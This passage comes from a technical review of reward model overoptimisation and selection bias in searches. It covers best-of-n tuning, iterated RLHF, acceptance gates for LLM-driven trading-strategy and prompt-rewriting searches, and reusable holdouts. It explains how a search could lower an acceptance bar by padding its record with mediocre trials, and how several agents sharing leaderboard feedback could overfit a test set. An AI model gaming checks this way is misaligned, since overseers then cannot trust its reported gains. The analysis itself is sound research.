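For example, suppose gold reward equals the percentile up to 0.95 but is zero for the top 5% of responses. Then $G(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$, which peaks at 0.62 with four samples and falls to 0.07 with 50. If only the top 1% were worthless, the best number of samples would be nine or ten, which is only about double, even though the worthless group is five times smaller.

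For soft best-of-n, developers should raise $t$ as long as a higher proxy reward still goes with a higher gold reward among the selected responses. They should stop when proxy percentile and gold reward have zero covariance among those responses.

$G$ can have more than one peak or trough, although the paper states that it has at most one for any bounded gold reward. Suppose gold reward is 1 between the 90th and 99th percentiles and above the 99.99th, and zero elsewhere. Expected gold reward then rises to 0.71 at about 25 samples, falls to 0.05 at about 460, and climbs towards 1 after that. The paper's claim does hold if $g$ has only one peak. Since HedgeTune needs gold scores anyway, developers can plot the whole curve instead of relying on a single solution.

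In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5%. Soft best-of-n with a tuned $t$ achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples up. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, soft best-of-n reached the peak gold reward without the later decline. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was $t=0$, which amounts to the starting policy.

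That test used about ten million gold-model scores, covering 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Human labels would be far scarcer, and a random sample would contain few of the responses with high proxy rewards, which determine where the curve turns. Developers could label more of these and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. They would also need to measure the gain on separate prompts, because choosing the setting that does best on one set of labels tends to overstate its gain on those labels.

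The closest idea in finance to HedgeTune is the minimum backtest length, but that limits how much luck can inflate the winning score, whereas HedgeTune measures whether more search still improves the choice.

### Adjusting caution to each prompt

One setting for all prompts may be too cautious for some and too aggressive for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes choosing the setting separately for each prompt, using only the proxy rewards of that prompt's candidate responses.

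They scale rewards from 0 to 1 and call a distribution heavy-tailed if many responses score close to 1. This differs from the meaning in Kwa and colleagues' work, which concerns very large errors. To measure the tail, they use a standard statistic called the Hill estimator. With $r_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th highest proxy reward,

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}.$$

$K$ is set to about the square root of the number of samples. With $K=3$, the estimate is 1.94 if the four highest rewards are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.80, and 0.17 if they are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50.

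The estimate determines a number $q$ between 1 and 2, which in turn sets how strongly the method favours high scores:

$$q=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}, \qquad \text{weight}=\left(1+(q-1)\,t\,\hat r\right)^{1/(q-1)}.$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the median of the tail estimates across prompts. The method picks each response with probability proportional to its weight. As $q$ approaches 1, the weight becomes $e^{t\hat r}$, as in soft best-of-n. At $q=2$, the weight increases linearly with the reward, as under Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty. The table shows how much more likely the method is to pick a response that scores 1 than one that scores 0.5 when $t=10$.

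| $q$ | Ratio of the two probabilities |
|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 |

If $\kappa_0$ were 0.5, the two prompts above would have $q$ of 1.80 and 1.25. The method is therefore more cautious when many responses score near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues argue that these scores are the least reliable, whereas a search among mostly low scores has to be aggressive to find the few good responses. Their theory supports this by comparing upper bounds on each method's loss, but this doesn't prove that the actual losses rank the same way.

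Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with several policies, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n often peaked and then declined, while the chi-squared method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails outperformed all three of these fixed methods in some combinations, such as competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter policy, but only matched the best of them in others. The paper presents these results as curves, which are better evidence for the general pattern than for the size of any particular gain.

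The tail estimate is also noisy, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt K$ of its value, or 18% with 1,024 samples and 38% with 49. It uses only proxy rewards, so it cannot distinguish a prompt with many good answers from one with many overrated answers. The nearest idea in finance is the deflated Sharpe ratio's correction for extreme returns, though Best-of-Tails measures the spread of scores across candidates.

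### Collecting new labels during optimisation

In iterated training, developers optimise a policy, collect comparisons of its new responses, retrain the reward model, and then optimise again. This resembles walk-forward testing. The new labels are a fair test of the policy until developers train on them. After that, they are in-sample for the next policy, so developers who want a test as well as a better reward model need to hold some back.

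Developers can also request new labels on the kinds of response that the search has started to favour. Investors can't target new price data in this way, because the market produces the same prices whichever strategy they pick. Targeted labels can remove some of the recurring error, $b$, but not the part that comes from annotators' mistaken preferences.

In the earlier three-response example, the starting policy writes the overrated response C 2% of the time, so about 2% of its comparisons are between C and the best response, A. A best-of-100 policy picks C 87% of the time and A almost all the rest, which raises this share to 23%. But a best-of-1,000 policy picks C practically every time. Comparing C with itself can't show whether A is better, so the developers would still need comparisons from earlier policies.

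Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, in $k$ equal rounds. Each round covers $d/k$ and gains $\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)$. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R = d\left(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\right),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than a single round would achieve. If $\alpha/\beta=2$, a single round peaks at $d=2.72$ with a gain of $2.72\beta$. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add $3.77\beta$, more than doubling the gain.

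The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. It can't hold for very large $k$, because it would predict unlimited gains from ever smaller steps. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails over very short distances. They also say that new rounds would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which they associate with $\alpha$.

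*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model provided preferences for 1,000 prompts. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds. Gold reward rose and overoptimisation decreased over the rounds, but for most methods the gains were small after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method.

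This supports the prediction that repeated rounds help, but it doesn't confirm the formula. Each round ran for the same 6,000 training steps instead of covering a quarter of a fixed distance. Continuing to train the latest policy in each round matches the formula's assumptions most closely, but it gave the worst results when the amount of preference data was kept constant by sampling from all rounds. Policies that continued from earlier ones often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy each time was more reliable, though it gave up the progress made in earlier rounds.

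Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from about 4,000 comparisons and the others from about 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so much of the advantage may come from more data rather than from labelling newer policies' responses.

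### Comparing the methods

| Method | Error it addresses | Extra data | Measured benefit | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious ensemble | Errors on which reward models disagree | None, but several reward models | Up to 30% more gold reward at 12,500 samples, or 75% with noisy labels | Errors shared by every model |
| Caution | Overrated unfamiliar responses | Unlabelled responses from the policy | 81.1% correct at 512 samples instead of 71.5% | Rejects good unusual responses and misses familiar errors |
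| HedgeTune | Searching past the peak | Gold scores, especially for high-scoring responses | About 10% more gold reward in a synthetic test | Can settle on the wrong peak |
| Best-of-Tails | The wrong level of caution for a prompt | None per prompt, but its settings need tuning | Beat or matched fixed rules in the reported examples | Noisy estimates based only on proxy rewards |
| Iterated training | Errors on the optimised policy's responses | New comparisons in every round | Gold reward rose over four rounds, with small gains after the third | Annotators' own errors, and policies that do not recover |

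These benefits are not directly comparable, partly because the gains for ensembles and caution are measured against searches that had already continued past their best point. On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n would have reached 79.3% if developers had known the best number of samples. That would have achieved 7.8 of the 9.6 percentage points that caution gained at 512 samples. Developers need correct answers or gold labels to find that number, but not to train caution's predictor.

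## Putting the correction inside the search

Finance researchers usually correct for selection luck after the search has ended. An automated search could instead apply a correction at every step to decide which candidates to keep and when to stop. Two studies from late 2026 tested this idea with language models. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) had models search for trading strategies, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) had models rewrite their own instructions.

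The two studies optimise Sharpe ratios on past prices and the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, rather than scores from a learned reward model. Both searches have a sound target but a limited sample, so the results are relevant to $e$, the part of a reward model's error that changes with a new sample, and to choosing checkpoints by noisy scores. They don't show whether a correction can stop a search from exploiting the recurring error $b$. Hu and Tang describe reward model overoptimisation as the corresponding phenomenon in training with human feedback, but they don't test it.

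### A bar that the search can lower

In Gençay's system, one language model proposes a trading strategy, a program backtests it, and a second model acts as a critic that guides the next proposal. A full run tries 100 candidates. The program also keeps a record of all trials and recalculates an acceptance bar after each one:

$$B=\sqrt{\mathcal V}\;m_N,$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the variance of the annualised Sharpe ratios so far and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. This is the bar from the deflated Sharpe ratio. A new strategy replaces the current best only if it has a higher Sharpe ratio and clears the bar. The program checks the winner again at the end, and if it fails, the run reports "no certifiable discovery".

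One might expect every extra trial to raise the bar, because more trials mean more luck. But a trial with an average score lowers it. Such a trial adds nothing to the sum of squared distances from the average, while the divisor in the variance rises from $N-1$ to $N$. The standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$, a relative fall of about $1/(2N)$. The other factor, $m_N$, is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which rises by only $1/(2N\ln N)$ in relative terms. Together,

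$$\Delta \ln B \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right).$$

Gençay calls this variance dilution. It also happens when a score is only close to average. The same calculation shows that adding a trial $z$ standard deviations from the average lowers the bar whenever $z^2$ is below $1-1/\ln N$. After 100 trials, this includes every candidate within about 0.9 standard deviations of the average, which is more than half of them if the scores are normal.

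A search could lower the bar by padding its record with mediocre strategies, which reduces the variance of the scores. Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a variance floor of 0.120, a value taken from earlier searches. The second is to always use the highest bar so far, so that the bar never falls. Suppose that 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the search then adds 30 trials with exactly average scores. The variance falls from 0.16 to about 0.08, but with the floor the calculation uses 0.120 instead.

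| Type of bar | After 30 trials | After 30 more average trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| With the variance floor | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Never falls | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A new strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 would fail the plain bar before the padding and pass it afterwards. With the floor, the bar drops to about 0.76 and then rises, because from then on only the number of trials affects it.

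Replacing $N$ with the effective number of trials would make the problem worse, because near-copies would then reduce both factors, the variance and the number of trials. Gençay therefore uses the full count in the bar and calculates the effective number only afterwards. The 100 trials were equivalent to only 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure and 10 to 32 by another.

Another solution is to use the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio, as Dehkordi and colleagues did, because average trials cannot dilute it.

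Gençay tested the defences by inserting 30 near-average trials into 12 recorded searches. The plain bar fell by a median of 0.18, and the bar with a floor by 0.05. The third bar never fell, as its definition guarantees. After the padding, at least one new strategy passed the plain bar in four searches, compared with one search for each of the other bars.

There is little evidence that the language models exploited the effect themselves. The median share of candidates that were near-copies of earlier ones was 69% when the critic could see a plain bar, 65% when it saw only the backtest results, and 64% with a bar that never falls. Each median comes from only three runs, and the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

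The bar that never falls has its own drawback, because an unusual strategy with a very bad score increases the variance and so raises the bar permanently. A search that already has a good candidate could therefore do better by adding harmless filler strategies than by exploring.

### What the gated searches reported

Gençay fixed the design before running 53 searches with two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most searches used 453 American stocks, with data from 2017–2021 for the search and 2022–2025 for the out-of-sample test. Others used 39 exchange-traded funds or added data from company accounts. In 37 searches a strategy had to clear the bar, and 36 of these ended with no reported discovery. The other 16 had no bar, and all ended with a reported strategy.

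To compare the two kinds of search, Gençay also tested a strategy from each gated run that reported no strategy. This was the last strategy to pass the bar when first tested, or the initial plan if none had passed. The table gives median out-of-sample Sharpe ratios for the main comparisons.

| Search | Without a bar | With a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks, GPT-4.1 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Stocks, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
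| Exchange-traded funds, GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Stocks with company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The 95% confidence interval included zero for every strategy in the study, even the one that passed, which had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.58. Gençay concludes that the bar changed what the system reported but not what it found. This fits the earlier point that applying the same bar to every candidate doesn't change their order.

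The results do not show that the rejected strategies were worthless. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 0.46. With that error, the interval for a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would include zero about 81% of the time. The searches also used the same market history and sometimes selected identical strategies, so the 53 runs provide much less evidence than 53 independent tests would.

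Each setting had only three to five runs, and Gençay did not plant a strategy with known skill to test whether it would clear the bar. The study therefore cannot measure how often the bar rejects good strategies. It may have done so in the searches with company accounts, where the median Sharpe ratio was 0.77 but none of the three gated runs reported a discovery.

Gençay also tried stopping a search once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials, about a twelfth of the full budget, and also produced no discoveries. Stopping early saves trials when there is nothing to find, but a search that stops at the ninth trial will miss any better strategy after it.

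### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang study a search in which each round builds on the last. A language model begins with a one-sentence instruction for a task, such as sorting questions into 50 categories. In each round it writes four new versions and scores them on a set of test items. Under the usual rule, which they call greedy acceptance, the best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The main runs reused the same test items for all 20 rounds, and Hu and Tang measured the real improvement on 600 held-out items.

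Their model treats the measured gain of version $k$ over the current instruction as

$$\hat g_k = g_k + c + u_k.$$

Here $g_k$ is the true gain, $c$ is an error that all the versions share because the program compares them with the same instruction on the same items, and $u_k$ is the version's own error. The shared error doesn't affect the ranking, so the usual shrinkage formula applies to the winner's lead over the average version. If the standard deviation is $s$ for the true gains and $\sigma_u$ for the separate errors, the real share of that lead is $h=s^2/(s^2+\sigma_u^2)$. On fresh test items $c$ averages zero, so the rest of the lead is how much the test overstates the winner's gain on average. If $s$ is 5 percentage points and $\sigma_u$ is 6.1 points with 16 test items, the best of four versions leads the average by 8.1 points, of which 3.3 are real. With 256 items, $\sigma_u$ falls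 to 1.5 points, and 4.9 of the 5.4-point lead are real.

The overstatement is worse among accepted versions because most proposals are harmful. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Suppose a version has a true effect of −5 points and its measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. Greedy acceptance keeps it only when noise adds more than 5 points to the measurement. In those cases noise adds 7.6 points on average, so a version that loses 5 points is recorded as gaining an average of 2.6.

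To check the model, Hu and Tang estimated $h$ from a search's own scores and used it to shrink each winner's lead over the other versions in the same round. With 16 items, the average lead was 5.0 points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the held-out value afterwards. Estimates from single runs were much less precise. These searches had used 256 items to choose their instructions, so the test shows how shrinkage works on smaller samples of items but not in a search that uses only 16.

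In actual searches with 16 items, versions accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. This agreement is partly luck, because the model's predictions for individual settings were off by several points in both directions. When a later version replaced an instruction that the search had already selected, the overstatement was only 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7.

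One explanation is what Hu and Tang call lock-in. An instruction chosen partly by luck has an inflated score on the reused items, and a new version has to beat that score. This works like a stricter acceptance rule and may also block real improvements. Their experiments are consistent with lock-in but do not isolate it from other causes.

### Isolated decisions and whole runs

Hu and Tang fixed the design of their main study in advance. They tested four settings with several acceptance rules and different numbers of test items, and ran eight searches for each combination. With greedy acceptance and 16 items, the final score on the reused items was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

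More items also led to better instructions on the question-sorting task. The held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 14.0 to 20.4 for one with 7 billion. On school mathematics, the difference was small and not significant, and no rule gained more than 3.1 points.

They compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives in complete searches:

- McNemar's test accepts the best version only if its advantage over the current instruction is statistically significant at the 5% level.
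- Select-then-confirm chooses a version on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- The calibrated gate shrinks each measured gain towards the average true gain in an earlier pilot experiment, and accepts the best version if its forecast is positive.

If the errors are independent and the pilot average is $\mu$, the calibrated gate requires a measured gain above $-\mu\,\sigma_u^2/s^2$. With $\mu=-5$ and the earlier figures for 16 items, the threshold is 7.5 points. One item is worth 6.25 points, so the new version must answer at least two more items correctly.

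A fourth rule, from *PACE* (Shawn, 2026), starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on each item answered correctly with only one of the two instructions. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The rule accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better than the old one, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

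The guarantee holds no matter when the test stops, but it covers only one decision, not a whole search. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds if the program first picks the best of several versions or reuses the items in later rounds.

The table gives the results with 16 items. The isolated decisions used fresh items each time.

| Rule | Held-out change per isolated decision | Final result compared with greedy acceptance |
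|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 points | – |
| McNemar's test | +0.06 | −7.4 and −12.3 points on question sorting |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | −1.6 points on average |
| Calibrated gate | +0.28 | −2.1 points on average |
| PACE | +0.02 | Not included in the main study |

All the alternatives did better than greedy acceptance on isolated decisions, mainly by accepting fewer versions, but none reliably did better over whole runs. Select-then-confirm and the calibrated gate did worse on average, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that those two rules are worse. On question sorting, McNemar's test clearly rejected too many useful changes. With 16 items, it accepted only three versions in 16 searches, while greedy acceptance accepted 41.

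PACE did better in Shawn's own experiments. Shawn added a harmful instruction that the search could remove for a large gain. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve held-out accuracy. PACE accepted only the removal. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With a milder harmful instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. This suggests that a strict rule works well for large improvements but can miss smaller ones.

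Shawn also found that greedy acceptance could make a model worse when no real improvement was available, in one case by 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in early runs, but it did not recur in their main study.

Changing the test items every round prevents lock-in, but in a small comparison with three runs of each kind, Hu and Tang found that it reduced the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. With fresh items, the search accepted twice as many changes, and a larger share of them were harmful. This result is only suggestive, because the runs with fresh items also had fewer valid versions to choose from.

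### Measuring the gain on unused items

The acceptance rules did not improve the final instructions, but a separate test can still measure how good they are. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the original and current instructions on items the search has never used. With 64 items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item search uses to compare candidates. The table shows how accurately different methods estimated the gain in 151 searches with 16 items.

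| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the reused items | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Score after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average error, but errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It cannot remove the error that all the candidates share. Testing on 64 unused items removed the bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. The average true gain was 6.2 points, so 64 items are too few to tell a typical gain from no gain in a single search. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

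The same problem affects established tools for improving prompts, such as GEPA, a program that rewrites instructions after examining a model's mistakes. Hu and Tang ran GEPA on two tasks, starting from an instruction it had already improved. With 16 validation items, it reported further gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, much closer to the held-out gains of 0.8 and 1.9.

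The larger validation set did not improve GEPA's final instructions. One reason may be that each candidate takes longer to test on 256 items than on 16, so GEPA has time to try fewer candidates. In the earlier comparison, which started from a one-sentence instruction, GEPA attempted about ten times as many revisions with 16 items as with 256.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate report called SIREN. After a search ends, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and gather items the search did not use. They repeatedly split these items in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. Their confidence intervals apply to the completed search and the fixed shortlist, and the method doesn't change which candidates the search finds.

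SIREN's estimate is also for a weighted mixture of candidates, not necessarily for the winner. In the main experiments, the weights are proportional to the exponential of the score. A candidate with 80% accuracy gets only 1.22 times the weight of one with 60%, so the estimate can be much closer to the shortlist's average accuracy than to its best member's.

### Reusing held-out data

Unused items give an unbiased estimate only until their results influence the search. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and random labels. They chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the held-out data, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new examples. Cross-validation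 would not have prevented this, because the attributes and the final classifier would still have been chosen and tested on the same data.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out set. For each question, a program called Thresholdout does the following:

1. Calculate the average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, return the training average.
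3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

As long as the training results are roughly right, the analyst learns little about the held-out set. The added noise also limits how much any single example can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced this approach to repeated data analysis.

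With high probability, every answer is close to the true average until the analyst has overfitted the training data too many times. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. This guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the population of interest, that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the analyst sees the held-out data only through the program.

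However, the theorem's guarantee requires about 14 million held-out examples for 100 questions, a budget of ten and answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, and the method prevented the false result with only 10,000 examples. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived another confidence bound for the method from the mean squared error of its answers.

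*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the narrower problem of keeping the best score on a competition leaderboard accurate. The method shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the step is 0.1, a participant can see only about ten improvements, however many entries they submit. This leaves relatively few possible histories of feedback, so the proof can bound the error for all of them at once.

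With $n$ test items and $k$ submissions, the Ladder's error in the best score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On an ordinary leaderboard, a participant can create an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ by submitting random answers, keeping the sets that score above average, and taking a majority vote for each item. The Ladder's error therefore grows far more slowly with the number of submissions. But its guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 4,000 items, 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.1, it allows an error of more than 0.2.

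Blum and Hardt also give a practical version that sets the step automatically, requiring an improvement of about one standard error. They call its significance test a heuristic because it doesn't account for repeated use. This version resisted the majority-vote attack in a simulation with 4,000 test labels. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it hardly changed the rankings, though that competition had shown little overfitting.

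The Ladder's guarantee applies to one account at a time. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a participant with $M$ accounts can increase the amount of test data needed in proportion to $M$. The same problem would arise if several AI agents each received feedback from one test set and shared what they learned.

Developers could use the Ladder to choose checkpoints if people compared each checkpoint's responses with those of the starting policy on a random sample of prompts. The feedback would then reflect human preferences, and the Ladder would limit overfitting to that sample. If proxy rewards replaced the human comparisons, the Ladder would not correct the reward model's own errors.
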